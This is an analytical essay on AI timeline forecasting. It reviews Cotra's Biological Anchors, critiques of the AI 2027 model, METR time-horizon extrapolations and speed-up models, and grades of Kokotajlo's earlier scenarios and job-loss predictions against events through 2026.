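In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published Biological Anchors, which became the most influential timeline model of the following few years. It estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI.

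Cotra first asked how much computation that would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several estimates from biology, the "anchors" of the title. The lowest was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. She put this at 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years), not much more than the roughly 10²³ that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems have performed in the history of evolution. The estimates in between were for training a neural network comparable to a brain, and they depended on how long the network had to work on a task before it could learn whether it had succeeded. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave a probability distribution covering many powers of ten.

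She then estimated how quickly training runs would reach the required size. Better algorithms would reduce the computation required, cheaper chips would make each operation cost less, and companies would spend more on training. Multiplying these three trends gives the growth in effective compute. For each year, the model uses the distribution of requirements to calculate the chance that the largest affordable training run would be big enough. That chance reaches 50% around 2050.

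### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this kind of estimate "the trick that never works". He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. In his view, an error in any of the three is enough to ruin the prediction, yet only the amount of existing computing power follows a steady trend, and people know almost nothing about how much AGI needs.

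Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who predicted the hardware well, but human-level AI did not arrive when he expected. In Yudkowsky's imagined conversation, Moravec says that even two errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. Exponential growth does keep the effect of such errors that small, but only if AI requires nothing more than a computer as fast as a brain. Yudkowsky also jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, calculating a date from it would require knowing today's minimum.

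Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replied that the model is useful for bounding the date but not for pinpointing it. By the time a company can afford to train transformative AI by an expensive brute-force method, some company will probably have done it by that method or a cheaper one. An unexpected idea could bring the date forward, but the brute-force method would still work.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of the exact GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar to GPT was a strong contender. Later results favour Karnofsky's view, since models built on the same basic design kept improving long after GPT-3. But developers also trained these models with reinforcement learning and let them compute for longer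 before answering, so nobody has run exactly the experiment Yudkowsky described.

Reading the model as a bound also makes it much less informative about when transformative AI will arrive, since "probably by 2050" is compatible with both 2027 and 2049. People who quoted 2050 as Cotra's forecast were reading her correctly, because she treated it as a rough central estimate. She reasoned that practical obstacles such as collecting data might delay AI even after the computation became affordable.

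Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that 2050 was thirty years away. According to "Platt's law", a half-serious generalisation, AI forecasters always predict strong AI in thirty years. Karnofsky answered that people who had read the same report reached medians ranging from under 15 years to 40. This is a good answer to the charge that the method automatically produces "thirty years", but it also means that the medians depended heavily on readers' own judgement.

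### One bad input

By 2026 people could check most of the model's inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares them with later figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI. The 2.8 in the table is the model's total divided by its figure for algorithms.

| Growth each year | Biological Anchors | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
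| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

In 2020, Cotra came close in predicting how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. About three quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She based this estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed score had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She reduced the rate to 1.3-fold because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on AGI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so even the unreduced figure would have been too low. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other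 main component.

Increasing by a factor of 10^12 takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to include AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With the later growth figures, his version gives 2030.

Astral Codex Ten finds this encouraging, because with one better number the model would have produced in 2020 roughly the forecast that many people make now. But nobody has checked the 2030 date against AGI's arrival, only against current opinion. The amount of computation that AGI requires, which Yudkowsky thought unknowable, is still unknown. Astral Codex Ten points out that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the result. The forecast therefore depends little on how Cotra weighted her guesses, but the true requirement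 could still lie outside all of them.

The critics' record is mixed too. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten judges that none has appeared. Yudkowsky had a stronger case that 2050 was too late, because either existing methods would succeed sooner or somebody would find better ones. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two numbers. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, and mentioned the little-researched figure for algorithms almost as an aside.

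Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn later thought the model overconfident because it treated important growth rates as single numbers instead of distributions. It allowed for enormous uncertainty about the computation required, where a tenfold error shifts the predicted date by only a couple of years, but too little uncertainty about growth, where a smaller error shifted the date by decades.

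### Counting doublings of task length

Since Cotra wrote in 2020, AI systems have become good enough to test on real work, and many later modellers extrapolate METR's time horizon for AI. They guess how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, then count how many more times the horizon must double to reach that length.

The growth rate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR expanded its task set. In January 2026, the best model could do five-hour tasks about half the time, and the long-run trend implied that this task length would rise to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that within weeks her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too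 conservative.

The threshold is harder to settle. The AI Futures Project tries to predict when AI will reach its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which AI becomes worth more to a leading AI company than its human programmers. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought this required AI that could do three-year tasks 80% of the time, while Lifland thought the tasks had to be about 125 years long. The difference is 5.4 doublings. Both then assumed 5.5 months per doubling, which makes the difference two and a half years. That is about the same as the gap between their median dates, though their other assumptions also differed.

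METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the tasks in the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. The results therefore depend more on how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of growth on the trend.

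The shape of the curve matters far more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling is easier than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The same assumption was already the main target of titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. It forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon began at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The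 doublings therefore take:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting length. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the curve rises from 15 minutes to ten years, Lifland's threshold at the time, in 37 months. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, the curve would still reach the threshold in just under 45 months. With a constant doubling time, starting from that shorter horizon would delay the threshold by more than 13 years.

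The example of an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon shows that AI's measured ability had surprisingly little influence on the date. The date depended mostly on the 10% figure, for which titotal found hardly any justification. A forecast for so weak an AI has no practical use, and the forecasters could fairly say that they meant the curve only as an approximation over a few years.

The forecasters argued for some acceleration on the grounds that someone who can carry out a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require many. Kokotajlo also argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would need an infinite horizon. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's December model, one reader objected that nobody spends more than about ten years of a career purely on programming, so AI could be superhuman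 with a finite horizon. Another replied that people can do things in an afternoon that a field mouse couldn't do in any amount of time. Both arguments for acceleration are reasonable, but a modeller can't use them to work out whether each doubling should be 10% faster than the last, or 2%.

Past data can't show which curve is right either. METR's graph had eleven points at the time, and titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to it that matched the data almost equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Using six curves, each with a plausible rationale, titotal got dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

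titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had put the effect of AI tools on algorithmic progress at 3–30%. This is a more damaging criticism than the poor fit to old data, because the model contradicted its own makers' beliefs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past. The two curves support him to some extent, since a close match wouldn't have shown which of them to trust.

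The forecasters rejected most of the critique but corrected several errors. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The forecasters argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. This is probably true for the people who build the model, because they have to state their assumptions and can then discover mistakes in them. It is less clear for outsiders, because a simulation with many parameters looks much more like evidence than a hunch does.

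### Measuring the speed-up instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that doesn't require a threshold in years of work. It uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at the leading AI companies. In the simple version, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches 20, when the Automated Coder arrives. If s is today's speed-up and D the doubling time, then:

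wait = D × log₂(19 ÷ (s − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table also includes a more cautious and a more aggressive starting point.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
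| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | Spring 2027 |

Subtracting 1 makes sense because a speed-up of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all. Kwa's model provides a deeper reason. Suppose AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest. By Amdahl's law, the work then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so a speed-up of 20 means that AI can do 95% of the work. Subtracting 1 leaves f/(1 − f), the odds that AI can do a given piece of the work. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effective compute grows exponentially, so these odds double at regular intervals.

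The threshold matters less here than it did with time horizons. The AI Futures Project's full model puts the Automated Coder at a speed-up of about 32 rather than 20, but with a five-month doubling time this adds only three and a half months. The current speed-up matters more, and nobody knows it well. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was a speed-up of 4. People who enjoy using a tool may overestimate how much time it saves them, and the respondents also work for the company that makes it.

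The doubling time is somewhat easier to estimate, because a constant bias can cancel out. If Anthropic's employees always report three times the true excess, the excess they report still doubles when the true excess doubles. Their reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought the growth was slower.

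Kwa's assumptions allow much slower growth. At his growth rates for early 2026, the odds double every 5 to 14 months, depending on how readily better AI turns into more automation. His median for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The difference is partly due to his milestone, which is more demanding than the Automated Coder, and partly due to the slower doubling.

### Medians that move

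The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its new model put the superhuman coder 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the Automated Coder about 18 months earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the dates moved only slightly earlier, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

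Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and moving in both directions is better than always moving the same way. Whether the revisions are reassuring depends on what caused them. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year version of the December shift roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
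| New estimates of parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of those five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from more careful thought about factors the forecasters could have considered in April 2025, such as research getting harder as it advances, and some came from a bug. The new model gave a 9% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive by the old model's median date, down from 50%. No discovery about AI caused that drop, so the 50% was poorly supported to begin with.

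One reader of the December model wrote that they trusted the group less after the move from 2027 to 2031. That is understandable, but the forecasters had never fully believed the old model. When it gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, and his judgement was better than the model.

The April revision looks more like an ordinary response to new evidence. In December Kokotajlo had expected the recent fast growth in time horizons to slow, since companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. New models kept to the fast trend, so he shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered his threshold from three years to one, which may have been correct but was based on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With four-month doublings,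 that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

These revisions suggest that readers should add a few years of uncertainty to the model's own distribution, especially on the late side. The model still seems useful for planning, because its medians have stayed within about five years of each other, but a five-year revision is large when the expected wait is only two to six years.

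### Three methods and one forecaster

In August Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating from coding speed-up, time horizons and revenue gave roughly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, so he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. A fourth method, which stretches the *AI 2027* timeline to match the pace of events so far, gave a similar date.

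The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it would be if three strangers had each built one, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three. Each method requires a judgement about something that nobody has observed, such as how much an AI company earns when it no longer needs programmers. Someone who feels that AI is about two years from automating coding will tend to find inputs that give that result plausible, even without doing the arithmetic. The methods also share the same projections of computing power and staff. The group acknowledges that its members may have been biased without noticing, and that Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before choosing his own inputs for it.

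The agreement still has some value because it shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with each other. If his beliefs about revenue had implied 2035 and his beliefs about coding had implied 2027, at least one set would have been wrong. But consistent beliefs can all be too optimistic. A better test would be to have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing the others' answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo have come closest to this by using the same model with their own inputs, and their dates have not converged.

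Kwa, who is outside the group, provides a partial check with a simpler model that he built in about 15 hours. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, ignores time horizons, and makes several deliberately cautious assumptions. After trying variations, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he took many of his inputs from other timeline models, so his result isn't independent either. His exception for stalled progress also covers most of what sceptics expect.

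### When AI does the research

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from Google DeepMind, explains why these models may become less reliable as AI improves. It estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but stresses that the true rate could be much higher or lower. It warns that exponential growth makes uncertainty expand so quickly that a median estimate may be of little use to people making decisions.

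Uncertainty about how fast effective compute will grow makes it harder to predict how capable AI will be in a given year than when it will reach a given level. If effective compute grows between 5-fold and 20-fold a year, then after ten years it will be between 10 million and 10 trillion times today's level. But a 10-billion-fold increase would take between 8 and 14 years, which is a much narrower range.

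Feedback can take away that advantage. If better AI speeds up AI research, progress may accelerate, but each improvement also takes more effort as researchers use up the easy ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe these as competing effects. A small difference between their rates determines the long-run result, and that difference is very hard to measure near the start.

Suppose AI's abilities double in the first twelve months, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before.

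| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 20 months | 3 years |
| The same | 24 months | 10 years |
| 20% longer | 26 months | 26 years |

After about two years, a forecaster would have to distinguish 20 months from 26 using measurements as rough as those of coding speed. The percentages are not extreme. For the period after AI takes over AI research, *AI 2027* assumed that doublings would get about 30% shorter. The December model's central estimate was that they would get 20% longer if better choices of experiment were the only source of improvement, but they got shorter in 38% of its simulations. Growth in computing power would speed up progress in all of these cases.

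Feedback has less effect on when the Automated Coder arrives, because AI would not yet have taken over most of the research. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for experiments that use scarce computing power. With the values Kwa considers plausible, 20 times as much labour for AI research makes the research only about 1.3 to 2.9 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The date of superintelligence depends much more on feedback, so its forecasts should have considerably wider ranges than those for automated coding.

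Genewein and colleagues recommend using several different models, tracking the share of AI research that AI does, and revising forecasts often. They also list factors that could end the acceleration, including shortages of data and money, and the difficulty of judging work that is better than any person's. Past data can't show when these would take effect. Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is hardly any data to use.

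## Detailed scenarios checked against events

A benchmark forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, while a detailed scenario of the coming years also covers how companies, governments and the public will respond. Grading a scenario against events can therefore show whether its writer predicted AI's abilities better than their consequences.

Kokotajlo wrote an early detailed scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was correct, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued in this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge from the scenario quickly.

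### From chatbots to agents

Kokotajlo thought companies would turn text predictors such as GPT-3 into chatbots. The chatbots would write "notes to self" before answering, which people now call chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers would also link many chatbots together into what he called "bureaucracies", now known as agent frameworks. He predicted that in 2025 companies would shift their focus from making models bigger to letting them run for longer before answering, and that in 2026 AI assistants would become useful for serious work.

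In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's scenario with him and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo said he had asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

He also made technical mistakes. He thought assistants would develop from language models trained on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he expected AI to master in 2025. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but companies produced useful agents by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse.

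### The internet that didn't split

Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda were much less accurate. He expected political campaigns in 2024 to use AI heavily to learn which content changed people's opinions and produce more of it. He also expected the internet to have divided by 2026 into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. In his story, the Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email program, social network and payment system.

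He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". AI propaganda did appear, but on a smaller scale than he had feared. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were using their moderation rules to help the left. He assumed they would soon use AI to do this more effectively, and that conservatives would respond by building their own platforms. Instead, the companies did less to help the left, and some began supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed.

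Kokotajlo still thinks the techniques he described are technically possible, and he may be right. He clearly foresaw an ability but misjudged its effects, because he was wrong about what companies would want to do with it. The size of the mistake is uncertain, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He also gave this verdict before the November 2026 midterm elections.

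His other predictions about society were more accurate. He wrote that AI would not have sped up world economic growth by 2026, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, an estimate that proved too low. He also predicted a struggle between the United States and China over chips, but placed it in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the American export restrictions came in late 2022. He expected people to keep asking chatbots about their feelings until companies let the chatbots give more interesting answers than a flat denial. He now considers that partly right, but thinks he gave too much weight to market forces.

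### Thirty-five claims and an hour of grading

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) divides the account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and grades each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three years | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half the predictions were right, which is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never meant as a list of confident forecasts. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The drop may be due to the longer time between prediction and event, or to a change of subject, since the story starts to discuss propaganda in 2024. The evaluator had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but didn't count the two groups separately.

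The grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, graded mostly by intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. One of the 35 predictions was that in 2022 "the hype is building", which could hardly have been wrong. Graders also disagree with each other. The evaluator listed the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The evaluator thought the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was among the worst, but a reader replied that it was "completely on the money".

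### How to grade *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI agents in 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Lifland told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team had tried to choose the most likely outcome on the main points, such as the timing and the government's involvement. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave their account of the AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

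Lifland also described a problem that affects any scenario. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that some dramatic event happens. The chance of at least one in two years is then about 52%, but a writer who picks the most likely outcome each month will never include one, so the story will be too uneventful. A writer who adds a particular dramatic event will probably pick the wrong one. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole scenario "came true".

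The AI Futures Project instead measures how fast events are moving along the path described in *AI 2027*. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and at $500 billion by October. Companies in the scenario reached $500 billion by June, so the real increase took about six months rather than two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace for 15 numerical predictions about 2025. The average was 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Their headline figure of 65% therefore depends on how much weight they gave computing power. Giving it less weight is reasonable, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what it will enable AI to do.

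In August 2026 the group put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. It had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slow. Dropping them may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

A single pace also conceals how differently the individual predictions turned out.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
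|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Growth in METR's time horizons can look on pace or slow, depending on which forecast curve it is compared with. The horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from the AI Futures Project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the scenario's website, which contained an error. Progress in how much AI speeds up research looked slow mainly because the group later lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. The group thinks this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

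In the story, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. If progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace, it would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on schedule, though they acknowledge that some were already true in April 2025. Agents attracted attention and then bungled tasks, and programmers began to hand over substantial work to them. One reader pointed out that the scenario describes companies updating their models "frequently" without defining the word.

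### China and public opinion

Some of the predicted events either happen or don't, so they have no pace to measure. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research. China's best researchers start to merge into one group, and the government builds a giant data centre for them beside a nuclear power plant. In August the AI Futures Project said this didn't seem to have happened, and in December Nardo noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still separate competitors.

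The same chapter's technical estimates about China did much better. The group still thinks 12% is a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's computing power for AI. It had estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, and a later analysis found a gap of about four months. The group therefore understood China's technical position quite well but failed to predict what its government would do. It also expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal hackers by then, and now doubts that any company is.

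The comparison is slightly unfair to the political prediction, because the group records a late benchmark result as slower progress, while a late government action looks like a miss. China's centralisation was predicted for mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, it would have been due between late August 2026 and January 2027. If it happens next spring, the prediction will look more like a late success than a failure.

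The group considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error. It had expected attention to rise, but the survey it used showed no increase. Its members still felt that people were much more aware of AI than a year earlier, and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure. A reader replied that the survey was more trustworthy than the members' impressions, because the members mostly hear from people who are excited or worried about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 68% of American adults call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025. That suggests familiarity has risen somewhat, but people can know about a technology without thinking it important.

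Another objection was that a measure of AI's pace should exclude public attention, since models don't improve any slower when voters ignore them. This seems right. Averaging AI's abilities and its social effects together makes it harder to see which of them the forecasters got wrong.

### Radiologists and call centres

Predictions about jobs often combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how that will affect employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His advice also assumed that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists.

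The forecast of what the software could do was at least partly right. By 2017 researchers were reporting software that beat radiologists at narrow tasks, such as detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. But the expected effect on radiologists' jobs didn't follow. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times*, also in 2025, that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

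Both can happen. Suppose radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans, and AI halves that part of the work. They can then do their old workload in five sixths of the time. If doctors respond by sending them 20% more work, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

Patients' wishes also matter. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they would prefer if AI were proven to read medical scans more accurately than people. Only 3% wanted AI alone, while 81% wanted AI and a human together. These answers might change if the human reading cost extra. Still, someone who in 2016 perfectly predicted the software's accuracy would also have needed to consider what patients wanted.

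Call centres are a more promising case for people who expect AI to replace workers, since chatbots can do much of the job without any equipment or licence. In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, the head of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, told the *Financial Times* that AI could remove almost all need for call centres in as little as a year. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. Employment has fallen, as Krithivasan expected, but far more slowly than he suggested it could.

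Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict even the predicted direction. Contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association, as *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*). Both reports can be correct. The Philippine figure includes other kinds of outsourced work, and the association has an interest in reporting growth. Companies that cut staff in rich countries may also move some of the remaining calls to cheaper countries.

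A forecaster could also have predicted total employment correctly but missed the pay cuts that some workers took when they changed jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who left found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

### Whether politics is harder to predict

Nardo uses Kokotajlo's scenarios to argue that past success at predicting AI will become a less reliable guide to the accuracy of future predictions. In Nardo's view, the course of AI depended mainly on technical progress until about mid-2026, but now increasingly depends on whether the United States and China negotiate, whether job losses cause a populist backlash, and whether tension over Taiwan interrupts the supply of chips.

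The evidence that political forecasts do worse than technical ones is weaker than it appears. Nardo lists five successes from the 2021 scenario, described as mostly technical, and four failures, described as mostly political or cultural. Only two of the successes, the progression from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run, are purely technical. The prediction that companies would earn back their training costs is economic, and the one about chatbots discussing their feelings is largely cultural. The list also leaves out the scenario's technical mistakes about Diplomacy and the chip shortage.

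The four failed predictions were about propaganda, separate internets, filter bubbles and political persuasion. All four depended on the assumption that powerful organisations would use AI aggressively to change people's opinions. If that assumption was wrong, the failures are closer to one mistake than to four.

Kokotajlo's political claims may also simply have been bolder than his technical ones. Chatbots were a natural next step from text predictors, but hardly anyone would have expected a Mormon payment system. The 2025 evaluation rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5, and every claim it marked wrong scored at least 3, meaning it was speculative or stranger. Kokotajlo was right about a struggle over chips, which was a modest political prediction, but his bold technical prediction about training assistants on games failed. A fair test would compare technical and political claims of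 equal difficulty, but seven wrong claims are too few for that.

China's centralisation is better evidence for Nardo, because the writers tried to choose the most likely outcome on government involvement. A third scenario, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives some further support. It predicted AGI by 2027 and an AI race between the United States and China. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which depended on what companies chose to publish as well as on technology. In the discussion of *How did Leo do* (2026), a grading done largely by the AI model Claude, a reader named the race with China as a possible weak point.

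Three scenarios are very few, and two of them share a lead author. Several graders are also close to the work. Kokotajlo graded himself, and Lifland helped to grade *AI 2027* and commented on the 2025 evaluation. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. Friendly grading could make all the scores too high, but it is less likely to explain the gap between technical and political predictions, since Kokotajlo readily admitted the political failures.

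Nardo also argues that forecasts have become less precise. Kokotajlo wrote a single story at a weekend workshop in 2021, looking five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team many months and covers a shorter period, yet it has two endings and wide probability distributions. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics, but there are other explanations. Lifland told Filan that the team added a second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly to avoid seeming too certain. *AI 2027* explains that it is less certain after 2026 because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo also thinks it covers more technological change than his 2021 story, despite the shorter period.

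The argument that politics now matters more doesn't depend on these grades. Since the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave politics out, even a perfect record on capabilities would not show that its members can predict a pause. A war over Taiwan could delay AGI by years, but some other political surprises, such as a separate Mormon internet, would hardly have affected when it arrives.

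## What a fixed date is good for in planning

A year attached to AI can be a prediction, such as "AGI by 2030", or a commitment, such as "We will have a national testing agency by 2030". People can keep, miss or postpone a commitment, and it may be useful even if they have no idea when AGI will arrive.

### Deadlines, waits and pauses

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking member states "to develop within the next year" a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight. One year would be a poor prediction of how long this will take. The same article calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at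 the end of December, and the UN has not yet selected a successor.

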